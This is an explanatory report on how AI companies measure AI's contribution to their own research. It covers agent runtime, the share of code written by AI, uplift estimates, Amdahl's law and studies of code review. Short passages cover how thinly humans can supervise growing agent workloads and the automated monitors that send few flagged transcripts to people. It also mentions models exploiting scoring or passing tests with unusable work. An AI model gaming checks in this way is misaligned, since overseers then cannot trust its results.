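# Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research: runtime, code, task success, compute, production use and discovery

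## The work of AI research and the quantities that can be counted

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI systems. It includes choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing code, analysing results and training models. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. The leading AI companies now hand much of it to their own models, and in 2026 two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published figures on how much.

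Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that a typical engineer at the company adds eight times as much code to its shared codebase each day as in 2024. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that in September Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its research and development as work that its model Claude "leads" while a human supervises. None of these numbers measures how much faster research goes. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its metrics.

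The speed matters because an AI system that could do all of AI research might help build a better successor, which could then build an even better one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such automation could bring forward both the benefits of AI and its destructive uses, and could leave people less able to check the work. They find no single metric that tracks automation perfectly and recommend reading several together, which requires knowing what each one counts.

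### How researchers improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers first train it to predict text, using a very large body of writing and code. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Researchers improve the next model by finding better data, training methods or software to run the training.

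Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divides this work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, suppose a researcher suspects that reinforcement learning wastes effort on tasks that the model always solves or never solves, since neither kind shows which attempts are better than others. She wants to train mainly on tasks that the model solves about half the time. Her team first *decides* whether to give the idea several weeks and some of the company's computing power ahead of rival ideas. She then *designs* a test that trains a small model twice, once with the old choice of tasks and once with the new, and sets in advance the score that will count as success. To *build* the test, she alters the training program, writes code that records how often the model solves each task, and prepares the evaluations, which are sets of problems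 for comparing the two models. To *run* it, she starts the jobs on a cluster of specialised chips, watches them and restarts any that crash.

For the *analysis*, she compares the two scores and checks that the gain exceeds the ordinary difference between two runs of the same method, and that the model has not found a way to exploit the scoring. Then she *communicates* the result to the colleagues responsible for the company's main models. So far she has improved only a small model, and the same change may do nothing for a large one. The team therefore repeats the loop at greater scale and cost, and only a gain that survives goes into what OpenAI calls a core training run. OpenAI describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive process aimed at getting gains into such runs, and says that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

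Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks in each. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher lists duties as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which would cover almost everything in the example. Epoch's own list has more than sixty tasks. It splits "run", for instance, into monitoring training runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service that customers use stable. Epoch worries that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and a task list at least shows which parts of the job a given measurement leaves out. Epoch concedes that the list describes how humans do research, and that future AI systems might make progress in entirely different ways.

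Some phases of AI research are easier to automate than others, as researchers expected before today's agents existed. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch. They judged writing code, debugging and monitoring runs easier to automate than choosing research directions or interpreting results. Two of them expected agents to implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, while one pessimist considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper bound. Eight interviews are a small sample. The optimists have been more accurate about timing, and the division between easier and harder tasks has held up well. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 account, Claude matches or beats skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in choosing goals.

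### Agents, subagents and tokens

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a computing cluster, to carry out a task. At each turn, the model reads the instruction and everything that has happened so far, then writes the next step, which might be a command or a change to a file. The surrounding software runs the step and returns the result to the model. The loop continues until the model reports that the task is finished or a person stops it. Earlier chatbots only suggested snippets of code, which an engineer copied by hand. Anthropic's code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself.

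Agents can start other agents, called subagents, which complicates any count of them. Suppose the researcher asks an agent why four of her training runs crashed. The agent takes one run and starts three subagents for the others, and all four work for two hours. If the company counts subagents, it records eight hours of agent runtime, or one agent-workday, for a single request, whether or not any of them finds the fault.

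Tokens are the units of text, often fragments of words, that a model reads and writes. Running a finished model to produce them is called inference, as distinct from training. Companies charge for inference by the token, so use is easy to express in money. OpenAI, for example, values its researchers' use of agents at the prices that outside customers pay. Two agents that run for the same hour can use very different numbers of tokens, because one may spend it waiting for a training job while the other writes without pause.

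The number of tokens also does not track the importance of the work. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by Epoch's scheme and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. This is only weak evidence that people still set the direction, because a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while its code fills thousands of lines.

### From resources to progress

The published quantities sit at different points on a chain that runs from what a company spends to how fast AI improves.

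| Stage | What one can count there |
|---|---|
| Resources used | Computing power, tokens, money, people's working hours |
| Activity | Agent runtime, lines of code, experiments started |
| Tasks completed | Requests that agents fulfil, with or without human help |
| Results adopted in production | Changes that enter a model or system the company trains or deploys |
| Discoveries | New and correct research results |
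| Rate of progress | The rise in the capability of the best models per year |

Using more resources does not necessarily mean more activity. A research team's token bill can double because the team switched to a more expensive model, or because the model writes longer reasoning before each step, even if the team runs no more experiments than before. Activity can also grow because of resources other than agents. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI links this to the spread of its coding agent, Codex, but adds that its available computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. More computing power would allow more experiments even if nobody used an agent.

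An agent can log many hours of runtime without completing a task, because a night spent on the wrong approach still counts. Even when an agent succeeds, people have often had to intervene by correcting it, redirecting it or taking over while it worked. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, cautioned in January against assuming that half as many interventions means half as much human labour. A more capable agent will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

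A completed task may still go unused. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that roughly half of the agents' code changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software, would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Those maintainers do not work on frontier models, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI companies, but work in any field can pass a test and still be unfit for use. In AI research, a result may also fail to hold at larger scale. In one Anthropic project, agents given an open problem in AI safety did far better than two human researchers in the experimental setting, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Other work may go unused because there is too much of it, and Anthropic reports having far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

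AI work that reaches production is often upkeep. In April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The fixes were useful, but nobody learned anything new from them about how to train a model. When a new result does appear, we also have to ask who found it. In an end-to-end discovery, AI would choose the question, do the work and judge the outcome. The safety project falls short of this because humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, although the agents designed every experiment. Discovery and production use also don't follow a fixed order. A discovery can precede its adoption by years, and upkeep can speed up research without any discovery.

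The last inference, from the number of discoveries to the rate of progress, is the hardest to make because discoveries differ enormously in size. Anthropic's view is that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design underlying current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could double its count of minor discoveries and barely change the rate of progress. Faster progress is also not enough to show that AI systems caused it by doing research, because the rate can rise for largely unrelated reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

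### Uplift and the counterfactual

Every claim that AI has sped something up compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. Uplift is a person's or team's output with AI divided by what the same people would have produced without it in the same time. A team that finishes six experiments in a month, and would have finished four without AI, has an uplift of 1.5. The six experiments are in the company's records, but someone has to estimate how many the team would have finished without AI.

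One way to estimate output without AI is to look at the past, as the eightfold code figure does, but between 2024 and 2026 a company also buys chips, hires people and rebuilds its tools. Another is to ask staff. Anthropic asked its research staff to compare their output with what they would have managed with no AI models at all, counting only the sort of project they would have taken on anyway. This wording specifies the counterfactual well, but the answers are still guesses, and Anthropic expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower than its staff believed. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI gives a more reliable comparison, but it makes some people work without their usual tools.

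It matters a good deal whether people would have worked on a project regardless. The engineer who oversaw the 800 fixes in April estimated that a human would have needed four years for them. But without Claude no one would have spent four years on them, and Anthropic presents the episode as work that would not otherwise have happened. Crediting Claude with four years of saved labour would assume that an engineer would otherwise have done the job. It is sounder to compare having the fixes with not having them, and that difference might be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

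Measuring output also requires a unit, such as the volume of work or its value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked respondents how AI had changed the value of their work. Volume can rise faster than value when AI reduces the effort of low-priority jobs enough that people start doing them, because each of these jobs adds to the amount of work done but may add little value.

### Amdahl's law

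Even a correct uplift for one kind of work does not carry over to the whole. A project contains steps that AI speeds up and steps that it does not, and the slow steps take as long as before. Computer engineers express this as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that get faster, and s is the factor by which they speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them coding, and coding becomes eight times as fast. The 50 hours of coding shrink to 6.25, so with the other 50 hours the project takes 56.25. The overall speed-up is 100/56.25, or about 1.8. If coding had filled 80 of the 100 hours, the total would fall to 30 hours and the speed-up would be about 3.3.

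If coding took no time at all, a project with p = 0.5 would still take the other 50 hours, so no coding agent can speed it up by more than a factor of 2. In general, the limit is 1/(1 − p), which is 5 at p = 0.8. A company near its limit gains more from speeding up a slow step slightly than from making coding much faster still.

The factor s is easy to overstate. It is the time a step took a person before AI divided by the total time it takes them with AI. METR's list of what to measure includes prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing some of the code by hand. If an eight-hour coding task now takes ten minutes of prompting, twenty of waiting and ninety of checking, s is 4, even though the agent finished in twenty minutes.

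In the 100-hour project, the steps that AI left untouched rise from half of the total time to almost nine-tenths once the other steps are faster. OpenAI anticipates this shift when it says that the least automatable tasks will take a larger share of researchers' effort. The untouched steps can also take longer than before. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once agents produced more code. Suppose review accounted for ten of the 50 untouched hours and now takes twenty. The project then needs 66.25 hours, and the speed-up drops from 1.8 to 1.5.

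The formula measures only time. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's productivity. An agent that helped a team avoid one bad project could save months while barely changing p, and one that made bad projects quicker to start could waste months while changing p substantially.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is a change in the amount of code produced, whereas s in the formula is the speed of producing a given amount, so the figure cannot be used directly as s. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that eight times the code is not eight times the research, and uses the bottleneck argument to work out what the rise could mean. Suppose every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and the other work had taken half the time. Faster coding could then at most double the research,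 and so at most double the code. An eightfold rise would require the other work to have taken no more than an eighth of the time. If it had taken more, then either researchers now write more code for each result, or the new code is wordier or less useful per line than the old. These explanations imply quite different uplifts, and they cannot be distinguished by the code count alone.

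## Agent runtime compared with human working time

AI companies report much of their agents' work in hours, but these hours can refer to four different quantities. For example, the eight-hour coding task in the discussion of Amdahl's law took a researcher ten minutes of prompting, twenty minutes of waiting and ninety minutes of checking when an agent wrote the code.

| Quantity | Definition | In this example |
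|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Time that agents spend running, added up over all of them | 20 minutes |
| Human task time | Time a skilled person would need without AI | 8 hours |
| Human time saved | Time people would have spent without AI, minus the time they spend with it | 6 hours |
| Supervision time | Time people spend instructing, watching, correcting and checking agents | 1 hour 40 minutes |

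The six hours saved assume that the researcher would otherwise have written the code herself, and that she sat idle while she waited.

Runtime can far exceed elapsed time because it adds together the hours each agent runs. In the Anthropic safety project where agents did better than two human researchers, nine agents ran in parallel for a combined 800 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That equals 100 eight-hour workdays, but if all nine ran throughout, the runs took less than four days.

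Researchers measure how long a task takes people by timing them, or else estimate it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers to do the tasks in its tests, and speeding up a tool for testing trading software, for example, took them about eight hours. OpenAI has a model estimate the human time from records of users' requests to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6 per cent of a sample of individual users had made at least one request that the model estimated at more than eight hours of human work. OpenAI describes these estimates as directional rather than exact.

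METR's time horizon is the length of a task for a human, which is easy to mistake for the model's runtime. Anthropic wrote in June that METR had found its model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but the model may finish a task of that length much sooner than a human would.

### OpenAI's ratio

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August, a ratio of agent runtime to human working time. An agent-workday is eight hours, so this is 24.8 agent-hours for each day that a researcher works, or about one agent running day and night. Jungco (2026) does the same arithmetic in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* and warns that the ratio does not establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. The warning is needed because OpenAI repeated the ratio in an essay about its business, in a passage on how much more work customers can now afford,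 where a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of output.

Before June, total agent runtime in OpenAI's research organisation was below total human labour. The ratio of agent runtime to human labour therefore at least tripled in about two and a half months. A change in headcount is unlikely to explain such a fast rise, so researchers must have been running agents for far longer than before.

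The ratio is an average across researchers whose AI use varies widely. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Their agent runtime probably varies widely too. OpenAI reported in June that, across the whole company, the heaviest one per cent of daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. Ten researchers could, for example, average 24.8 hours if nine ran agents for ten hours each and the tenth ran them for 158.

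OpenAI also reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. It counts each person's peak for the day, including subagents. A researcher whose agent runs three subagents for five minutes therefore counts the same as one who keeps four agents busy all day.

The ratio is uncertain partly because OpenAI uses a standard eight-hour workday but doesn't explain how it counted the hours people worked. If it credited eight hours to people who worked ten, agents ran for about 2.5 hours per human hour, not 3.1. Its "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, and including the rest would raise the ratio.

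### Hard cases for counting runtime

Suppose an agent spends ten minutes setting up a training job and then waits ten hours for it to finish. A company that counts the whole session records more than ten hours of runtime, while one that counts only the time the agent spends writing or running commands records ten minutes. The longer figure is a fair measure of how long the researcher left the agent in charge, but not of how much the agent did.

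If she gives the same task to five agents for two hours each and keeps the best result, she uses ten agent-hours to get one result. The extra eight hours may be useful if a single agent usually fails, but she has not done five times as much research. Failed runs can add more hours to the total than successful ones, because an agent that finds a fault can stop, while one that doesn't may keep looking.

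By contrast, a faster model lowers the ratio of agent runtime to human working time. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), mentions a setting that makes its model Claude Opus 4.6 write 2.5 times as fast. If OpenAI's agents did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55, even though researchers would get their results sooner.

Total agent-hours also depend on how the company counts subagents. If an agent waits for two hours while three subagents work, the company can record two agent-hours by counting only the agent that the researcher started, six by counting only the subagents, or eight by counting all four. OpenAI mentions subagents only when it explains its figures on simultaneous use. Jungco writes that subagents also count towards the 3.1 figure, but attributes this to another website, MLQ, and OpenAI's own description leaves this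 unclear.

OpenAI also does not say how it treats waiting, duplicate attempts or failed runs. The phrase "total agent runtime" suggests that the figure includes duplicates and failures. If it also includes waiting, that would raise the ratio and could explain part of its increase over time. Monitoring training runs was among the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August, and an agent that watches a training run may spend most of its time waiting.

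### Anthropic's count of running agents

Anthropic has published a count of agents rather than their total hours. Raj and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* both reported that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* put the number at over 30,000 at the company and did not limit it to one platform. If the figure does cover only that platform, the company-wide total could be higher.

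Anthropic's 30,000 is a count of agents at one moment, and OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio given without a headcount, so the two figures can't show whether Anthropic uses far more agents. Converting the count into hours requires assuming that 30,000 is the average over the whole day and that all of these agents are running. They would then run for 720,000 agent-hours, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays, every day. Dividing the workdays by the number of people at work would give a ratio of 30 for 3,000 people or 60 for 1,500; both headcounts are invented for illustration.

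Even if the true headcount were known, the two companies may be counting different things. An agent waiting overnight for its user to answer a question might be among Anthropic's 30,000 but add nothing to a count of runtime. Anthropic's figure covers engineering as well as research.

Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, which gives a rough idea of how busy these agents are. If all the decisions came from 30,000 agents running throughout the month, each agent made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace would fit agents that spend much of their time waiting for commands or training jobs to finish. The estimate is uncertain because the billion decisions may come from a different set of agents or be only part of what these agents did.

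### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A large total of agent-hours can come from a few long runs or many short ones. In a February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic timed each run, or turn, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

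Almost 2,000 turns of median length would add up to 24.8 agent-hours, as would 33 turns of 45 minutes each. OpenAI's ratio would be 3.1 in both cases, although a researcher who hands over 33 long pieces of work relies on agents quite differently from one who gives 2,000 short instructions. Anthropic's data cannot show which case is closer to how agents are used at OpenAI, because the data cover all interactive users of Claude Code, mostly on programming tasks, and end half a year before OpenAI's figure.

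The longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users also came to trust the agent with more ambitious work. This is plausible, but the user base was also changing. Anthropic suggests that the later decline came partly from a doubling of the user base between January and mid-February. This would be a composition effect, in which a figure changes because the mix of cases changes, rather than because of a change within any kind of case.

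Subagents also affect turn length and summed runtime differently. Four subagents that split an hour's work equally can finish it in 15 minutes, but their runtimes still add up to an hour. A company that moved from single agents to teams of subagents could therefore report shorter turns even though its agents did as much work as before.

### Spending at list prices

Over 240 working days, $600 a day comes to $144,000 and $7,000 a day to about $1.7 million. These sums use the list prices that outside customers pay, not what OpenAI spends. OpenAI runs the models itself, so its cost per token can differ from the price it charges.

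OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily spending starts near zero in February. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, spending reached about $150 in June, stayed near that level into July and then climbed steeply to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that it climbed because researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the rise may reflect both heavier use and a higher price per token, and the median alone does not show how much each contributed.

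Spending, like runtime, is an input to research. METR (2026) noted in July that the resulting improvement becomes visible only later, once a model has the new capabilities. Spending does matter for competition between companies. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink argues that companies with large budgets for running models and early access to the best ones could widen their lead. For that to happen, the spending has to produce better research, and we can't tell from a price list whether it does.

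### Delegation and supervision

The ratio measures delegation well. When agents go from running for less time than people work to running for three times as long, researchers have changed how they work, whatever the quality of the results. The growth is also some evidence that researchers find agents useful, since they would probably stop starting agents that only wasted their time. This evidence would be stronger if researchers paid for the tokens themselves. When the company pays, a researcher can start a fifth agent even if it is unlikely to succeed, because she mainly risks the time it takes to read the result.

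The ratio also limits how closely a researcher can supervise her agents. If she spent an entire eight-hour day supervising 24.8 agent-hours, she could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes of undivided attention. If she spent two hours a day on it, she could give each less than five minutes. In early June or before, when runtime was below human labour, she could in principle have watched every agent-hour in full. The limit applies even if many of the agents' hours are wasted, although an agent that is only waiting needs less attention than one that is changing code.

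People seem to adapt by checking fewer steps in advance. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They still supervised it, but they intervened when something seemed to be going wrong instead of approving every action. This takes less time per agent-hour, but it works only if the person notices the problem.

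With 30,000 agents, people cannot read most of the warnings. Anthropic's automated monitor checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out, and a second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. Mint reported that the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a human.

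## How much code AI writes, and what the volume shows

Unlike runtime, a count of code measures something agents produced. But a claim such as "AI writes 80 per cent of our code" can refer to any of several counts.

| What a company counts | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | Code that an autocomplete tool proposes and a programmer keeps |
| Lines written | All code, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes |
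| Lines merged | Lines that enter the codebase, the shared code that the company maintains |
| Commits | Recorded bundles of related changes, each of which a programmer can undo |
| Pull requests | Proposals to merge a set of changes, which colleagues can review first |
| Releases | Numbered versions of a program, packaged for people to use |

Suppose a researcher has an agent write 1,000 lines of code. Nine hundred are scripts that plot her results, and she deletes them afterwards. The other 100 change the training program, and she replaces 20 of them with her own before merging. AI wrote 98 per cent of all the lines written (1,000 of 1,020), but 80 per cent of the merged lines. If the company labels whole pull requests as AI-written or not, the merged code may count as 100 per cent AI-written.

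### Anthropic's and Google's figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, like the 900 deleted lines in the example.

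Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include machine-generated files that no person typed. The remaining 20 per cent or less therefore doesn't measure how much people wrote. Anthropic does not explain how it classifies lines that Claude wrote and an engineer then edited, and its method could make the figure too high.

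The choice of what to count had already caused confusion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an earlier interview that AI was writing 90 per cent of the code on many of the company's teams, though "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that the share depends on whether it includes single-use scripts and commands. Redwood believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90 per cent of merged lines.

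Google's reported share of new code generated by AI rose from about 25 to 50 and then 75 per cent. The first figure, which chief executive Sundar Pichai announced in 2024, was for code that AI generates and engineers then review and accept. That is closer to Anthropic's merged lines than to its looser estimate. But it could include accepted autocomplete suggestions as well as changes that an agent wrote from start to finish, so the tripling doesn't show how much more of the job Google has handed over to AI.

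Anthropic's other figure, the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer per day, measures volume. The company compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one place and with 2021 to 2025 in another, which probably makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until 2025. The use of an average matters more. Anthropic speaks of the typical engineer, but Kwa reads the figure as total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few people who run many agents could raise it a lot. Most of the rise is recent, since the multiple was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

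If Claude wrote 80 per cent of eight times the old volume, the rest comes to 1.6 times the old volume, so the code not attributed to Claude could have grown too. Much of that remainder is probably machine-generated files, or work by Claude that the attribution system missed. Its growth would not show that engineers type more than they used to, and one Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months.

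### What people contribute when AI writes the code

The share of lines written by AI measures who typed the code, which is only part of the job. Compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor, have long written practically all such instructions, yet programmers still decide what software does. In the example, the 20 lines that the researcher replaced may have contained an error that would have ruined the experiment. The count also leaves out her idea of which tasks to train on.

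Redwood Research therefore doubts that the share of code written by AI is a good measure of automation, since nobody knows how to convert it into a speed-up for engineers. A reader of the Redwood post suggested asking instead how much longer Anthropic would take to ship the next Claude if it didn't use the current one for coding. That is the right comparison, but it can't be worked out from line counts.

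When AI makes code easier to produce, people also choose to write different things. Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. This code still has some value. If AI makes someone 25 times as fast at a job, and she chooses to spend an hour on it instead of writing important code by hand, her output would have taken 25 hours without AI. It should be worth at least as much as one hour of the important code, but each line might be worth only a twenty-fifth as much as a line of the important code.

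It is less clear how much of this code gets merged. A commenter on Redwood Research's post argued that developers at good organisations are responsible for the quality of their pull requests, so a large amount of low-value merged code would imply that standards had dropped sharply. This objection is reasonable for faulty code, but weaker for code that works and wasn't much needed.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

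To estimate researchers' uplift from the eightfold rise, Kwa starts from a standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which output depends on the amount of code, C, and the amount of other work, N:

research output = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that a new line of code is as useful and concise as an old one, that AI does not speed up other work, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Under this formula, researchers still do best by spending half their time coding, so N doesn't change. Eight times the code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

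Cobb-Douglas builds in an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Kwa relaxes it by introducing the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra code is of little use without more of everything else. When σ is high, code can largely stand in for other work. If M is the multiple of code produced, g the speed-up per hour of coding and U the researcher's uplift, then:

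U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa knows M, which is 8, so for each value of σ he can solve for the other two.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up g | Time spent coding with AI | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. With a low σ, researchers shift their time to other work, so coding must have become enormously faster to yield eight times the code in the little time left. With a high σ, they code almost all day, so eight times the code takes a much smaller speed-up per hour. The cancellation is partly luck, because it works best when M is near e², or about 7.4. At a multiple of 30, the uplift would depend heavily on σ.

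Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, because they would imply that coding is more than 23 times as fast and takes up less than 17 per cent of researchers' time. He then allows for AI speeding up routine code more than high-stakes code. If the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of that on routine code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

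The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa holds fixed for simplicity. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9 if researchers spent 30 per cent of their time coding before AI, and 4.3 if they spent 70 per cent. Any share below a third gives an uplift below 2, even if every new line of code is as good as the old ones.

Kwa's assumption about the lines is also doubtful. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, leaves a 4.4-fold rise and an uplift of roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the rise, since AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. Even so, a growing amount of the code could still add little to research.

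Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. With β at 0.5, the uplift would be about 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a large conclusion from a single metric.

A reader of Kwa's post challenged the assumption that people divide their time well. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that code can replace other work fairly easily, but one could equally assume that it can't and conclude that people are writing too much code. The same reader suspected that most of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing it may be rational for a company that wants customers, even if it doesn't make research faster.

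Even if Kwa is right that AI's help is equivalent to each researcher working 2.5 times as fast, AI progress as a whole would speed up by less, because it also depends on computing power. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.83 times as fast would make research and development as a whole only 1.77 times as fast. His estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

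### From lines of code to releases

Evidence from other software suggests that a large rise in code can go with a much smaller rise in finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, by combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It compared the change in each adopter's output with the change for a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

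The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a finished pull request. The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption as a multiple of the output expected without the tools, which is estimated from the comparison.

| What they counted | Interactive agents alone | All three generations |
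|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The last column adds together effects from different groups of developers. Its figure for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

With interactive agents, these developers changed 8.4 times as many lines, close to Anthropic's eightfold rise, but published only 1.2 times as many releases. The gap may well be different at Anthropic. The averages count occasional and full-time programmers equally, and commits rose by only 62 per cent among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217 per cent among the least active. Releases are also a poor measure of research results, because a change to a training program can matter a great deal without leading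 to a release.

The study covers only public projects, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. People often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23 per cent rise in commits. This is far below the 109 per cent for interactive agents, so the bias probably explains only a small part of the effect on commits.

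They attribute the shrinking effects to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. From the autocomplete data, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the code that arrives from one stage and the human effort at the next. Kwa's σ measures something slightly different, but he rules out values in this range. With σ at 0.25, his equations would require coding at Anthropic to be about 270 times as fast and to take up 1.5 per cent of researchers' time. If code is that hard to substitute for other work, wordier or less useful code is the likelier explanation.

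More app releases don't necessarily mean more use. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, which is how the researchers measured use, stayed roughly the same.

### Human review as a bottleneck

Review is one of the stages that delay code. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds as well.

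The most detailed account of what happens to code review comes from a study outside the AI labs, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

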